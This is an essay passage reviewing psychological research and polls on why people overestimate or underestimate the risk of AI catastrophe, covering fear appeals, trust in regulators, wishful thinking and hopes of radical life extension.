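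PauseAI supports its argument with comparisons to other disasters, but offers no measurements of how people react to warnings about AI. It describes survivors of the September 11 attacks who took an average of six minutes to start leaving the towers, and the managers who didn't believe an engineer's warning that the space shuttle *Challenger* would explode. Both dangers were real, so these examples can't show whether someone who ignores a warning about AI is making the same mistake. PauseAI acknowledges that people have also ignored many predictions of the end of the world, and have been right every time so far. It recommends being patient with people who think the warnings about AI are another such prediction.

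The AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio provides more direct evidence because he described his own motives. He took a long time to accept that AI could be dangerous, and later said in an interview quoted by PauseAI that he "didn't want to think too much about it." His explanation was that it is hard to feel good about your work and also accept that it might endanger humanity. This is an emotional motive in the strict sense, although it has more to do with pride than with fear of death. Bengio gave this explanation after he had changed his mind, and people don't always remember correctly why they used to believe something. If his explanation is right, someone who has spent ten years warning about AI could, for similar reasons, find it hard to accept that the danger had been small all along.

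Trippenbach and colleagues go further than PauseAI, arguing that a slogan like "if anyone builds it, everyone dies" reminds people of their own death, which sets off psychological defenses and leads most of them to dismiss the message. They also suggest that many people may be inherently unable to engage with the risk of extinction. Their argument relies mainly on terror management theory, which has done poorly in large replications. Other researchers have tested more directly whether frightening messages backfire.

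### Do frightening messages cause denial?

A fear appeal is a message that tries to persuade people by describing the harm they will suffer if they ignore it. *Appealing to Fear* (Tannenbaum et al., 2015) combined 248 samples totaling 27,372 participants. On average, fear appeals changed attitudes, intentions and behavior in the intended direction by 0.29 standard deviations, so an average person who received one would be more persuaded than about 61% of the comparison group. Fear appeals worked better when they also described something effective people could do, and *Appealing to Fear* identified no circumstances in which they backfired.

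Most of this work concerned health, where the advice might be to stop smoking or get a test. A reader can't take a similar step to protect herself from extinction, which may make her more likely to avoid thinking about it. Researchers could test whether the pattern holds for AI.

In the largest experiments on AI, by Hoes and Gilardi, reading about future catastrophe raised concern about it. The University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios* explains that participants read headlines, and that the researchers wanted to know whether talk of extinction distracts people from present harms, such as discrimination and misinformation. They found that it doesn't. They weren't studying denial, but if frightening headlines usually caused denial, concern about catastrophe should have fallen. Headlines are only mildly frightening, though, and a vivid account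 of one's family dying might have a different effect.

For a master's dissertation at Oxford, Johanna Roniger randomly assigned 1,200 Americans to read nothing or one of three articles about catastrophic AI risk. One article was frightening, another emphasized promising efforts to reduce the danger, and the third moved from fear to hope. Participants then rated the risk from 1 (extremely low) to 7 (extremely high).

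The frightening article raised ratings the most. It increased the share choosing 7 from 2% to 9% and cut the share choosing 1 to about a third of its level in the group that read nothing. If many readers had defended themselves by dismissing the danger, more of them should have chosen 1. People who read the frightening article also expressed a somewhat stronger intention to look for more information and to talk about AI risk, which is the opposite of avoidance. The hopeful article had a similar effect.

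The frightening article lost some of its effect because readers found it less credible than the hopeful one. Roniger acknowledges that she tested many things without firm hypotheses. She also wrote only one article of each kind, and the frightening one left out the efforts to reduce the risk, so its information may have raised the ratings as much as its emotion did. She did not check whether anyone later looked for more information. *If trying to communicate about AI risks, make it vivid* reports a study in which 1,794 people from the United States, Britain and Australia rated their concern before and after reading one of several stories, and concern rose after every story.

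Soares, who coauthored the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, gave the Harvard audience the message that Trippenbach and colleagues expect people to dismiss. He spoke for about 13 minutes. Greg Kestin, who coauthored the survey with him, then questioned him for 35 minutes and raised counterarguments, such as the possibility that AI systems trained on human writing will understand human values better. Of the 89 people whose answers Kestin and Soares could compare, 29 raised their estimates and six lowered them. The median rose from about 50% to 70%, but participants chose between seven ranges, so this was a move from one range to the next. None of the ten self-described experts raised their estimates and two lowered them, but these numbers are too small to mean much.

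This audience had chosen to attend, and 40 of its members answered the first survey but not the second. If all 40 had lowered their estimates, 46 people in total would have lowered them and only 29 would have raised them. That is very unlikely, since most of the 40 probably left early or didn't bother to answer on their phones. But the 40 would include anyone who walked out because they couldn't bear to listen.

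### Which messages people prefer

Trippenbach and colleagues tested their own advice on 1,063 Americans in October 2025. They wrote 18 short messages, three on each of six themes: jobs, children, inequality, mental health, weapons of mass destruction and extinction. Each participant answered 15 questions. Each question showed four messages, and the participant picked the one that would do most to make them take action, such as signing a petition, and the one that would do least. Messages about jobs and children did best overall, and messages about extinction did worst.

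This method shows how messages rank but not whether any of them work. Suppose a message about jobs would persuade 30% of people to sign a petition and a message about extinction would persuade 25%. If everyone preferred the message about jobs, the message about extinction would lose every comparison with it, despite persuading a quarter of the public. People could also rank the messages this way without being in denial, because almost everyone thinks losing a job is more likely than extinction, and they may think a petition can do more about job losses.

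*From Catastrophic to Concrete* is advocacy as well as research. Trippenbach and colleagues work for the Seismic Foundation, Blue State and the Centre for Future Generations, and they openly aim to build public demand for stricter regulation. They believe that AI could cause extinction, so they have no obvious wish to play down the danger. The ranking doesn't test their claim that people can't face the subject of extinction. Their advice to talk about jobs and children may be good campaign strategy even if that claim is false.

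### The people who never open the article

In all of these experiments, researchers gave people a message and then measured what they thought. The results are fairly strong evidence that ordinary readers don't respond to a frightening message about AI by lowering their estimate of the risk. They are much weaker evidence about avoidance, because people who avoid a subject never read the message. They may scroll past the headline or stop listening when someone brings it up. People may also avoid the subject for reasons other than fear, such as relying on the government to deal with dangers they don't understand.

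Researchers could measure avoidance by adapting the herpes experiment. They would offer people a choice between an article on the dangers of AI and one on the history of bicycles. The articles would be equally long, so rational inattention would be less of a problem. The researchers would randomly vary a bonus for choosing the AI article to find out how large it must be for half of the participants to choose it. Other participants would choose between the bicycle article and one arguing that AI is safe.

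Some people would choose the bicycle article because they are tired of AI, but they should need about the same bonus to read either AI article. If people with a low p(doom) needed a bigger bonus to read the warning than the reassurance, they might be avoiding fear or might just dislike reading things they disagree with. Asking them beforehand how each article would make them feel would help to separate these reasons. The researchers should ask people with a high p(doom) too, because some of them may need a bigger bonus to read the reassurance.

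## Trust that authorities will handle the danger

Someone who assumes that competent people are dealing with AI has little reason to read about its dangers. Dana makes this assumption about most things. She has never inspected the brakes on the school bus, for example, because she assumes someone else has. Psychologists who study trust in institutions think that people trust them partly because they want to feel safe, whether or not the institutions deserve it. This seems to apply well to AI, but the experiments supporting it are small, and polls suggest that many people don't trust anyone to manage AI.

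### Defending the system and looking for order

In 1994, John Jost and Mahzarin Banaji proposed that people want to see the social arrangements they live under as fair and legitimate, even when those arrangements put them at a disadvantage. They called this system justification. People who justify the status quo come to see it as "what should be" rather than just putting up with it, the psychologist Aaron Kay explains in the Association for Psychological Science's *Why Do People Defend Unjust, Inept, and Corrupt Systems?*

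*God and the government* (Kay, Gaucher and colleagues, 2008) proposed compensatory control, a theory that starts from a different motive. People find it unpleasant to think that events are random, so when they feel unable to control their own lives, they believe more strongly in a God or a government that has things under control. Across 67 countries, a weaker sense of personal control went with more support for government control.

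The two motives should lead to different behavior when an institution fails. Suppose Dana learns that her government's AI inspectors have never inspected anything. If she wants to defend the system, she would probably make excuses for them. If she only wants someone in control, she can give up on the inspectors and put her faith in God, or in the engineers at Anthropic. Kay and his colleagues proposed that religion and government can substitute for each other in this way in *For God (or) country* (2010). Scientific American's *In God We Trust* calls the relationship "hydraulic" because faith in one should rise when faith in the other falls.

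The theories overlap in practice. In *On Social Stability and Social Change*, Kay and Justin Friesen write that people are made to justify a system when it is threatened, when they depend on it, when they can't leave it, and when they have little personal control. In experiments, people who felt more dependent on their university became more supportive of its funding decisions. In another experiment, reminding people that a system is hard to leave made them more forgiving of its faults and harsher toward its critics.

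AI seems to meet all four conditions. A catastrophe would threaten every existing institution. Ordinary people depend on governments and a few companies to prevent it, they can't escape it by moving, and they can do little about it alone. If the theories are right, a warning like Hubinger's should make many people trust the authorities *more*.

### From a confusing text to an unread article

Shepherd and Kay, in *On the Perpetuation of Ignorance* (2012), proposed that such trust keeps people ignorant. When an issue seems too complex to understand, people feel dependent on the government to deal with it. Criticizing something they depend on is uncomfortable, so they trust it more. They then avoid learning about the issue, because they might find out that the government isn't coping. Shepherd and Kay tested these links in five studies. Ratings in the table run from 1 to 9, except avoidance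 in the last row, which runs from 1 to 7.

| Participants and subject | Links tested | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 48 Canadian students; two experimental kinds of fusion power | Complexity to trust | Trust averaged 6.31 after a technical description and 5.39 after a simple one |
| 46 Canadian students; a biofuel | Complexity to dependence to trust | Dependence 5.13 against 4.28; trust 5.37 against 4.53 |
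| 163 Americans; oil running out | Complexity to avoidance | People who found energy policy more complex wanted to know less, but only if they had read that oil would last 40 years rather than 240 |
| 197 Americans; the economy after a recession | Complexity to avoidance | Among those hit hardest, a complex description reduced interest in gloomy and vague headlines but not in cheerful ones |
| 58 Canadians; the economy | The whole chain | Dependence 4.83 against 3.64; trust 4.94 against 3.66; avoidance 3.12 against 2.40 |

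The last study also measured helplessness. Participants ticked which of 18 things they could do to get through the recession, such as growing food or walking dogs. Those who had read the complex description ticked about five, and the others about seven.

Some of these results are hard to explain without a motive. People who were bored by a complicated subject should have avoided it whether the oil would last 40 years or 240, and should have skipped the cheerful headlines too. In the biofuel study, the technical description also made students more willing to let politicians, rather than scientists, have the final say on energy. People who defer to experts because a subject is difficult should prefer the scientists. Even so, the students' average support for giving politicians the final say was only 4.17, below the middle of the scale.

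The evidence is weaker than five successes out of five suggests. If a technical description raises trust by as much as Shepherd and Kay observed in their first two studies, experiments of that size would each detect the effect only a little over half the time, and both would detect it less than 30% of the time. Several of their results were only just significant. They randomly assigned the descriptions, but not dependence or trust, so their evidence for those steps in the chain is correlational. The people least affected by the recession became more interested in gloomy headlines after reading the complex description, the opposite of what the theory might suggest. Even the participants who felt most lost still wanted, on balance, to know, scoring 3.12 out of 7 on avoidance.

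### A precedent in the environment

*System Justification, the Denial of Global Warming* (Feygina, Jost and Goldsmith, 2010), probably the closest precedent for AI, found that people with a stronger tendency to justify the system were more likely to deny environmental problems and less committed to doing anything about them. The Association for Psychological Science's *The Mind of the Climate Change Skeptic* describes the scale that measured this tendency. People score high if they agree, for example, that most policies benefit society as a whole and that American politics generally works properly. Scores also statistically explained part of the difference in environmental attitudes between men and women, and between conservatives and liberals.

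These are correlations, and someone may think the political system works well *because* she sees no environmental crisis that it has failed to prevent. The comparison with AI is also imperfect. Environmental damage comes from the way people already live, so admitting it means criticizing the status quo. AI companies are part of the status quo too, but they promise to overturn much of it. Someone fond of existing arrangements could dismiss warnings about AI because they imply that respected companies are doing harm, or take them seriously because she doesn't want machines to replace her doctor and her local newspaper. System justification doesn't clearly predict either response.

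### Weak manipulations and disputed motives

Evidence for compensatory control has not replicated well. In the original experiment on God, participants recalled a pleasant recent event over which they had either total control or none, then rated how likely it was that God controls events. Each group had about nine people. *Compensatory control and religious beliefs* (Hoogeveen, Wagenmakers and colleagues, 2018), which Kay coauthored, repeated the experiment with 438 Dutch and 391 American participants. The data were about five times more likely under no effect than under the predicted effect in the Netherlands, and about 11 times more likely in the United States. FORRT's *God and the government* entry lists no other replication of the 2008 paper.

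This failure doesn't refute the theory, because recalling an uncontrollable event didn't make people feel any less in control of their lives. The event could be too minor to have that effect, as when one participant recalled a neighbor paying for dinner. The study also asked about God, not government. But other attempts to manipulate control have done no better. Van Elk and Lodder's *Experimental manipulations of personal control do not increase illusory pattern perception* (2018) found no effect in any of seven experiments, and its reanalysis of earlier studies found strong signs of publication bias. The better evidence for the theory is correlational. Americans who felt less in control of their lives believed somewhat more in a controlling God, but there was no such link among the Dutch. Hoogeveen and colleagues suggest that the Dutch may rely on government or science instead.

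Jost, Liviatan and colleagues claim in *System Justification* that even the poorest people often endorse inequality. This looks like strong evidence of a motive to defend the system, because they gain nothing from it. Critics question how often this happens, and say that poor people who support the system may expect to rise within it or may be loyal to their country. For AI, system justification theory suggests that the people whose jobs are most at risk may feel reassured, while a theory based on self-interest suggests that shareholders may.

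### Who trusts whom to manage AI

Most Americans have little confidence in the institutions managing AI, which is evidence against the idea that dangerous and confusing technologies usually make people trust the authorities. Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026) surveyed 5,119 American adults in February 2026. The Next Web (2026) reports that 67% had little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI effectively, and 59% had little or none in American companies to develop it responsibly.

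An earlier Pew survey covered 25 countries in the first months of 2025. The first row of the table comes from Pew Research Center's *Trust in own country to regulate use of AI*, the next three from its *Trust in the EU, U.S. and China to regulate use of AI*, and the last from Inside Telecom's *Nobody Trusts Anyone to Regulate AI, Research Finds*.

| Trust to regulate AI effectively | Trust | Don't trust |
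|---|---|---|
| Own country (median of 25 countries) | 55% | 32% |
| European Union (median) | 53% | 34% |
| United States (median) | 37% | 48% |
| China (median) | 27% | 60% |
| Own country, Americans only | 44% | 47% |

Pew asked Americans about "trust" in one survey and "confidence" in the other, so the 20-point difference between its 2025 and 2026 figures doesn't show that distrust rose by that much. It's also unclear whether Americans are the most distrustful. The Ukrainian site dev.ua reports that in Stanford University's AI Index for 2026, 31% of Americans trusted their government to regulate AI responsibly, the lowest share of any country surveyed. But in Pew's survey, 22% of Greeks trusted theirs.

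With this much distrust, faith in the government is unlikely to explain why most unworried Americans are unworried, though it could explain why some are. If 67% lack confidence in the government and 59% lack confidence in companies, between 26% and 59% must lack confidence in both. So between 41% and 74% of Americans may still have some confidence in at least one, and according to compensatory control, one is enough. People may also have been thinking about fake videos or job losses when they answered. Dana could doubt that her government will regulate chatbots sensibly, yet assume that the army would step in before the machines took over.

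Trust in authorities could reassure more people in India, where 89% trust their country to regulate AI and 71% trust it a lot. About two-thirds or more trust their own country to do so in Indonesia, Israel, Germany, the Netherlands, Australia and South Africa. Some of these people could be trusting regulators because they want to feel reassured, but high trust isn't evidence of that motive. Germans, for example, may have good reasons to think well of their regulators.

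In the United States, Republicans may now be more likely than Democrats to feel reassured. In March 2025, soon after a Republican president took office, 54% of Republicans had at least some trust in the country to regulate AI, compared with 36% of Democrats. Pew Research Center's *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP* (2026) reports that this is a reversal. Party loyalty seems to explain the change better than a need to believe in the system itself, because a person with that need should have less reason to change her mind when the other party wins an election.

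### Trusting a regulator as passengers trust an airline

Trust in authority can also be perfectly reasonable. Let *h* be the chance that AI would cause a catastrophe if nobody tried to prevent it, and *q* the chance that governments and companies would succeed in preventing one. Then

*p* = *h*(1 − *q*).

Suppose Dana puts *h* at 20% all day. In the morning she is 95% confident in the authorities, so her *p* is 1%. Hubinger's warning then cuts her confidence to 25%, which raises her *p* to 15% even though her view of AI itself hasn't changed. She may have a good reason for the change, since a warning from someone who works at an AI company is evidence about whether such companies have the problem under control.

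When Dana boards a plane, she also relies on people whose work she doesn't understand, but her trust has a basis. Airliners make tens of millions of flights a year, and very few crash. When one does, investigators publish what went wrong, and regulators can act on it. After two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed within five months in 2018 and 2019, authorities around the world grounded the model. If planes began crashing every week, Dana would stop flying. Shepherd and Kay likewise think it makes sense to leave a tumor to a doctor and an unstable building to an engineer.

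Motivated trust should increase when an article makes AI sound more dangerous or more complicated, even if the article doesn't mention regulators. Shepherd and Kay point out that complexity by itself is a reason to trust the government less, because a more complicated problem is harder for officials too. Motivated trust should also persist after people read bad news about the regulator, or depend on their never reading any.

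A lot of trust in AI regulation probably isn't wishful thinking. Someone who knows that flying is safe may assume that governments will regulate AI just as well. That may be a poor generalization, because aviation regulators learned much of what they know from crashes, and nobody could learn from an AI catastrophe that killed everyone.

### Whether distrust feeds alarm

Distrust can raise p(doom) in the same equation by lowering *q*. Someone who has watched her government mishandle a flood has some reason to expect it to mishandle AI. But distrust, like trust, can have emotional motives. A person who already hates technology executives may enjoy a story in which they destroy the world, and blaming a single enemy may restore her sense of control.

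The polls are consistent with a link between distrust and worry, but they don't show what causes it. Pew Research Center found that people who are more excited than concerned about AI tend to have more trust in the EU, the United States and China to regulate it. Trust may make these people less worried, or they may like AI for other reasons and so assume that whoever is in charge of it is doing a decent job.

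An experiment could test whether news of a government failure raises people's estimates of AI risk through reasonable inference or by making them gloomier in general. Researchers would give a random half of the participants a true account of such a failure, then ask everyone how likely an AI catastrophe is and how likely a large earthquake is. The account might reasonably raise the AI estimate, but no government can prevent an earthquake, so an equal rise in the earthquake estimate would point to general gloom.

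People who lose faith in the authorities may not become frightened. If the hydraulic idea is right, some will turn to God instead. In another of Kay and colleagues' experiments, people who read a text questioning whether external systems are useful then overestimated their own control. Someone who has given up on regulators might similarly overestimate what her petition can do.

Distrust can even lower p(doom) by making people doubt the warnings. Luis, the illustrator, trusts AI companies less than Dana does. When he learns that Hubinger works at one, he dismisses the warning as advertising and puts the risk close to zero. A poll limited to trust in AI companies would put him and Dana in the same group.

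## Hopes for cures, long life and abundance

Someone whose mother has Alzheimer's disease may want governments and companies to build AI because it might find a cure, even if she trusts neither to control it. People who worry about AI often suspect that hopes like this make enthusiasts underestimate the danger. Such hopes may have that effect, but a person can also see the danger clearly and decide that the chance of a cure is worth the risk.

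### What enthusiasts hope for

In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, describes what he hopes millions of copies of an AI system smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields could achieve. He thinks much of the progress in biology comes from major discoveries, such as the gene-editing technique CRISPR, that happen about once a year, and that AI could make them at least ten times as often. Experiments on animals and patients would still take time, so he guesses that AI would fit the next 50 to 100 years of progress in biology and medicine into 5 to 10 years.

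Amodei thinks that by the end of that period, doctors could prevent nearly all natural infectious disease, cut cancer deaths by 95% or more, and cure most mental illness. People might live to 150. After that they might reach "escape velocity," where medicine extends their lives faster than they age, though he says there is no guarantee this is biologically possible. At Davos in January 2025 he called a doubled lifespan "not at all crazy," PYMNTS reported in *Anthropic CEO Sees AI-Powered Advances Doubling Human Lifespans*. The inventor Ray Kurzweil has promoted a similar idea for decades. His 2004 book with the physician Terry Grossman is subtitled *Live Long Enough to Live Forever*.

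Amodei supports the figure of a 150-year lifespan by noting that life expectancy rose from about 40 to about 75 during the twentieth century. But as he acknowledges, that rise came mostly from preventing early deaths, especially in childhood. The rise is therefore weak evidence that a healthy 70-year-old could live to 150.

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) uses these hopes in an argument about when to build superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. He answers the slogan "if anyone builds it, everyone dies" by observing that everyone will also die if nobody builds it, at a rate of about 170,000 people a day. He compares building it to risky surgery for a fatal illness. He assumes that if superintelligence goes well, people of every age could have the yearly death rate of a healthy 20-year-old, which implies a life expectancy of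 about 1,400 years. He also expects a much richer world in which each year of life is better than it is now.

### What 330 Americans hoped and feared

Most people's hopes are more modest. In *The Hall of AI Fears and Hopes*, Moreira, Constantinides and colleagues (2025) asked 330 Americans, chosen to resemble the population in age, sex, ethnicity and politics, to write down their hopes and fears about AI. Job losses came up most often, 144 times. Medicine and social services came up 74 times, mostly as hopes for cures and better diagnoses. Irresponsible uses of AI, such as crime and surveillance, came up 66 times, and help with routine tasks 65 times. Losing control of AI wasn't among the five most common themes, though some of the most fearful participants mentioned it.

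Participants also rated their fear and their hope from 0 to 10. On average, hope was 0.8 points higher. (The paper's formula subtracts hope from fear, but its text treats positive scores as hopeful.) This difference doesn't show how strong the feelings are, since someone who feels neither fear nor hope about AI and someone who feels both intensely would each score zero. The ratings also can't show whether hopeful people think a catastrophe is unlikely, or fairly likely but worth risking.

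### Accepting a risk and underestimating it

Suppose Dana's father, Frank, has 20 years left to live. Someone offers him a choice between those 20 years and a gamble on superintelligence, which would give him 1,000 years with probability 1 − *p* and kill him immediately with probability *p*. If he cares only about the expected number of years he will live, he should accept when

1,000 × (1 − *p*) > 20,

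which is true for any *p* below 98%.

Frank could therefore agree with the most worried people in the field that *p* is 90% and still want companies to go ahead, which would be a *preference*. He would have a *bias* if he first thought *p* was 30%, then lowered it to 10% after learning how much he stood to gain, with no new evidence about the danger. His friends might not be able to tell the difference, since in both cases he argues for building AI quickly. To find out, they would have to ask him for his *p* separately from what he wants done.

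Alarm doesn't require a false belief either. Luis, the illustrator, doesn't want to live for 1,000 years and expects AI to make his life worse. He could put *p* at 0.1% and still reasonably want companies to stop, because he sees nothing to gain.

The 98% also depends on Frank valuing the thousandth year as much as the first. Bostrom notes that few people would flip a coin to decide between doubling their remaining lifespan and dying immediately, although the expected number of years is the same as if they declined. If Frank values extra years less the more he already has, by an amount that Bostrom considers typical in health economics, his limit falls only to about 94%. But if he cares 3% less about each year than about the one before, it falls to about 61%.

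### Counting other people and the option of waiting

Frank would also be gambling with everyone else's life. A surgeon needs only the patient's consent, but Frank would be risking the lives of many people who would refuse. In *Full Speed Ahead*, the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström calls the case for rushing abhorrent. He is 58, so he might gain a great deal if superintelligence went well, but he fears it will kill him before he is 65.

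Caring about his family doesn't necessarily make Frank more cautious. Suppose Dana has 45 years left and her daughter has 75, and all three would get 1,000 years if the gamble succeeded. Together they would be risking 140 years for a chance at 3,000, so Frank should accept any *p* below about 95%. Caring about them affects his decision much more if he can also wait.

Suppose safety research reduces *p* by 10% a year, so that a risk of 50% becomes 45% after one year and 40.5% after two. Waiting makes the gamble safer, but Frank has about a 5% chance of dying each year before he can take it. In Bostrom's basic model, the best time to launch is when the risk has fallen to

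*p* = (*m*₀ − *m*₁) / (*m*₀ + *r*),

where *m*₀ and *m*₁ are the yearly death rates before and after a successful launch, and *r* is the rate at which the risk falls. For Frank, *m*₀ is 1/20, *m*₁ is 1/1,000 and *r* is about 0.105, which gives 32%. So a man who would accept a 98% risk if he had to choose now or never should refuse anything above 32% if he can wait. If *p* starts at 50%, he should wait a little over four years.

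For Dana, the same formula gives 17%, after about ten years. For her daughter, it gives 10%, after about fifteen. The model assumes a constant yearly chance of dying, but a child is very unlikely to die in the next decade, so her daughter should probably wait even longer. The three of them could agree on every fact about AI and still want different launch dates. Bostrom likewise thinks that old, sick and poor people should generally prefer an earlier launch. He adds that an old man may accept a delay for his grandchildren's sake, and a young woman may want to hurry for her father's.

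*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* also shows how much the best launch time depends on the assumptions. In its basic model, if the risk starts at 50% and safety research makes no progress, it is best to launch at once. If people also care 3% less about each year than the one before, it is best never to launch.

Bostrom counts only people who are already alive and leaves future generations for another paper. Including them could completely change how much risk is acceptable. If humanity would otherwise survive for a million years at its present size, its future would contain a million years of life for each person alive today. Suppose superintelligence would give today's people about 1,000 extra years each and do nothing for their descendants. It would be worth only about a 0.1% risk of extinction. If it also made every future life twice as good, the limit would go back up to about 50%.

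| What Frank takes into account | Highest *p* he should accept |
|---|---|
| The expected years of his own life | 98% |
| The same, if extra years gradually matter less to him | 94% |
| The same, if he cares 3% less about each successive year | 61% |
| The expected years of his own life, if he can wait while the risk falls by 10% a year | 32% |
| Humanity's next million years, if AI helps only people alive today | 0.1% |

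Damon Binder's *A Simple Model of AGI Deployment Risk* (2021) considers the decision to deploy AGI from humanity's point of view. Binder was surprised by how easily it could be rational to accept a risk of a few percent, and he worried that people who care mainly about their own survival should be willing to accept much larger risks.

### Whether wanting something makes it seem likely

Frank's hopes might still change his estimate of *p* through wishful thinking, which psychologists also call desirability bias.

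People often expect what they want. Before the 1932 presidential election, 93% of Roosevelt's supporters predicted that he would win, and 73% of Hoover's supporters predicted that Hoover would. In *What will mobile and virtual work look like in the future?*, a study of expert forecasts, the panel also tended to rate developments they found more desirable as more probable, with a correlation of 0.43 for the future. But Krizan and Windschitl (2007), in *The Influence of Outcome Desirability on Optimism*, point out that such correlations don't show that wanting something makes people expect it. Roosevelt's supporters may have admired him for qualities that also made him likely to win, and some voters may have backed whichever candidate they expected to win.

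Krizan and Windschitl found only 30 studies in which researchers had varied how desirable an outcome was. In the most common kind, the experimenter tells participants what share of the cards in a deck are marked, and whether drawing a marked card will win or lose them money. Participants then predict whether the next card will be marked. They predict a marked card more often when it would win them money, and offering a reward for accuracy doesn't reduce this bias much.

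That is wishful thinking, but it usually disappears when the experimenter asks for the *chance* of drawing a marked card instead of a yes-or-no prediction. Krizan and Windschitl (2009), in *Wishful Thinking about the Future*, summarize the results of their review this way:

| Type of event | Yes-or-no predictions | Estimates of likelihood |
|---|---|---|
| Pure chance, such as card draws | Large effect | Essentially no effect |
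| Other events, such as competitions | No studies | An effect overall, but it varied a lot between seven studies |

They suspect that people guess optimistically when they have no better way to choose. The bias is largest when exactly half the cards are marked, which makes an optimistic guess as likely to be right as a pessimistic one. In a later experiment, people predicted the answers to trivia questions and could win more if certain answers were correct. They showed almost no bias, except on questions so hard that both answers seemed equally plausible.

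### From card games to elections

Later evidence from real events is less reassuring. Massey et al. (2011), in *Hope Over Experience*, followed people who predicted sports results throughout a season. They were as optimistic about their favorite teams after four months as after four weeks, and the researchers traced this optimism to their desire for those teams to win.

In *The Heart Trumps the Head*, Tappin, van der Leer and McKay (2017) studied 900 people before the 2016 American presidential election. They asked participants which candidate they wanted to win and which they thought would win, showed them evidence about the likely result, and then asked for their prediction again. Participants changed their minds more when the evidence favored the candidate they wanted, whether or not it agreed with what they already believed. The researchers had fixed their plan in advance, which makes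 the result more credible, but they couldn't randomly assign people to want a particular candidate.

Forecasting the effects of AI is more like predicting an election than a card draw, because people have to interpret conflicting evidence and nobody can tell them the odds. Wishful thinking could even be stronger about AI than about elections. Krizan and Windschitl suggest that people restrain their hopes when making forecasts because they don't want to be proved wrong or disappointed, but people who wrongly dismiss the risk of extinction wouldn't be alive to experience either. On the other hand, p(doom) is an estimate of likelihood, and wishful thinking has been harder to detect in those. It may have more influence on people who answer a pollster's question without having thought about it, since they are closer to guessing.

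Strong feelings about an outcome could also make it seem more likely. Krizan and Windschitl describe a proposal by Joachim Vosgerau that people mistake their excitement or dread about an event for a sign that it will happen. If he is right, Frank's longing to live 1,000 years might make success seem more likely to him, and his horror of catastrophe might make that seem more likely too.

It is also hard to explain disagreements about AI by wishful thinking, because almost everyone wants to survive. Wishful thinking should therefore lower nearly everyone's p(doom), including that of people who campaign against AI. It could explain why Frank's estimate is lower than Dana's only if it affected him more, perhaps because he has more to gain from an early launch.

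Researchers could test whether hope of being saved lowers people's estimates of AI risk by recruiting a group of 70-year-olds. A random half would read about a future AI whose treatments are expected to restore youth at any age. The others would read about an equally powerful AI whose treatments are expected to work only for people who start before 50. Everyone would then estimate the chance that the AI causes a catastrophe. Both groups would have the same reasons to think the AI was capable and dangerous, so if the first group gave lower estimates, the likely reason would be their hope of being saved. An experiment that only varied the size of the benefits would show this less clearly, because people tend to judge a more useful technology to be safer even when they have no personal stake in it.

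### Illness, age and grief

If hope for a cure lowers p(doom), people who are ill, old or recently bereaved might give lower estimates than others. The surveys of AI risk discussed so far don't compare the estimates of ill or bereaved people with anyone else's, so it would be a guess to say that a particular cancer patient thinks AI is safe because she needs it to be.

The little evidence there is about age doesn't fit the theory well. In Moreira and colleagues' survey, participants over 38 were less hopeful about AI than younger ones. If having less time left made people more hopeful about AI, the older group should have been more hopeful. But 38 is a poor dividing line, because most 45-year-olds aren't counting on AI to save them from dying. Participants who knew less about AI were also less hopeful, and age may be related to how much they knew. The finding also concerns hopefulness rather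 than estimates of risk.

Grief could have opposite effects on different people. A widow whose husband died of cancer may want AI to cure it before anyone else goes through the same thing. Another widow may have no interest in living for 1,000 years without her husband.

Researchers could learn more by questioning people who are waiting for biopsy results. They would ask each person for her p(doom) and the highest risk of catastrophe she would accept in exchange for much faster medical progress, then repeat both questions after the result. A patient with bad news might accept a higher risk because she has fewer years to lose, which would be a reasonable change in preference. If her p(doom) also fell, although she had learned nothing about AI, that would suggest wishful thinking. The researchers would have to consider whether fear of death, rather than wishful thinking, had changed her estimate.

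### When hope is a reason for alarm

Many of the people who worry most about AI share the enthusiasts' hopes. Amodei says people sometimes take him for a pessimist because he talks so much about the risks. He says he does so largely because they are the only obstacle to a very good future. He thinks most people underestimate both the possible benefits and the dangers. According to Bostrom, even Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who want a worldwide ban on developing superintelligence, seem to favor building it after a very long delay.

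Their position makes sense if the benefits will still be available later. Suppose Dana is confident that careful researchers will defeat aging within her lifetime. She would then lose 1,000 years of life in a catastrophe instead of 45, so she has more reason to fear one than someone who expects to die at 85. Bostrom gives a similar example. If people became confident that medicine would slow age-related decline by 90% within five years, even without superintelligence, it might make sense for them to wait 50 years before launching superintelligence.

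Bostrom is a different kind of counterexample. He wants the benefits soon, but his argument for accepting a high risk doesn't depend on claiming that the risk is low. His 2014 book about the dangers of superintelligence had already pointed out that people now alive have a reason to favor speed, according to *Superintelligence 27*, a set of reading-group notes on the book.

These few prominent people can't show how hope affects everyone else. A survey might find that people with greater hopes for AI also give higher estimates of the danger, because they expect it to be more powerful. Wishful thinking could still be lowering their estimates. Someone who would otherwise have said 40% might say 25%, and still seem alarmed to someone who said 2%.

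## Meaning and heroic purpose

Critics of people who fear AI often suspect them of benefiting from their fear. A person who believes the world is in danger may gain an important job, admirers and close friends. Dana's friend Priya has seemed happier since she joined the campaign against superhuman AI. If those rewards explain her belief, similar ones might explain why other people devote their lives to building AI.

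### What a believer might gain

One possible emotional reward of believing that AI is dangerous is the feeling that one's work matters. In a 2023 essay for his venture capital firm a16z, the investor Marc Andreessen accused AI developers of boasting when they warn about their own creations. He quoted John von Neumann's remark about Robert Oppenheimer, who led the laboratory that built the first atomic bomb: "Some people confess guilt to claim credit for the sin." An engineer who says her code might end the world is also saying that it is extraordinarily powerful. Andreessen advises ignoring what such developers say and watching what they do, since they keep building AI. But a developer could sincerely think that AI is dangerous and that a careful company should build it before a careless one does.

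Some people worried about AI risk recognize this motive in themselves. Joep Meindertsma, the founder of PauseAI, discussed it with Igor Ivanov, a psychotherapist whose clients include people working on AI safety, soon after Britain's AI safety summit of November 2023. Ivanov said he enjoyed being one of the smart people working on "maybe the most important problem in the world" and added, "My ego likes this."

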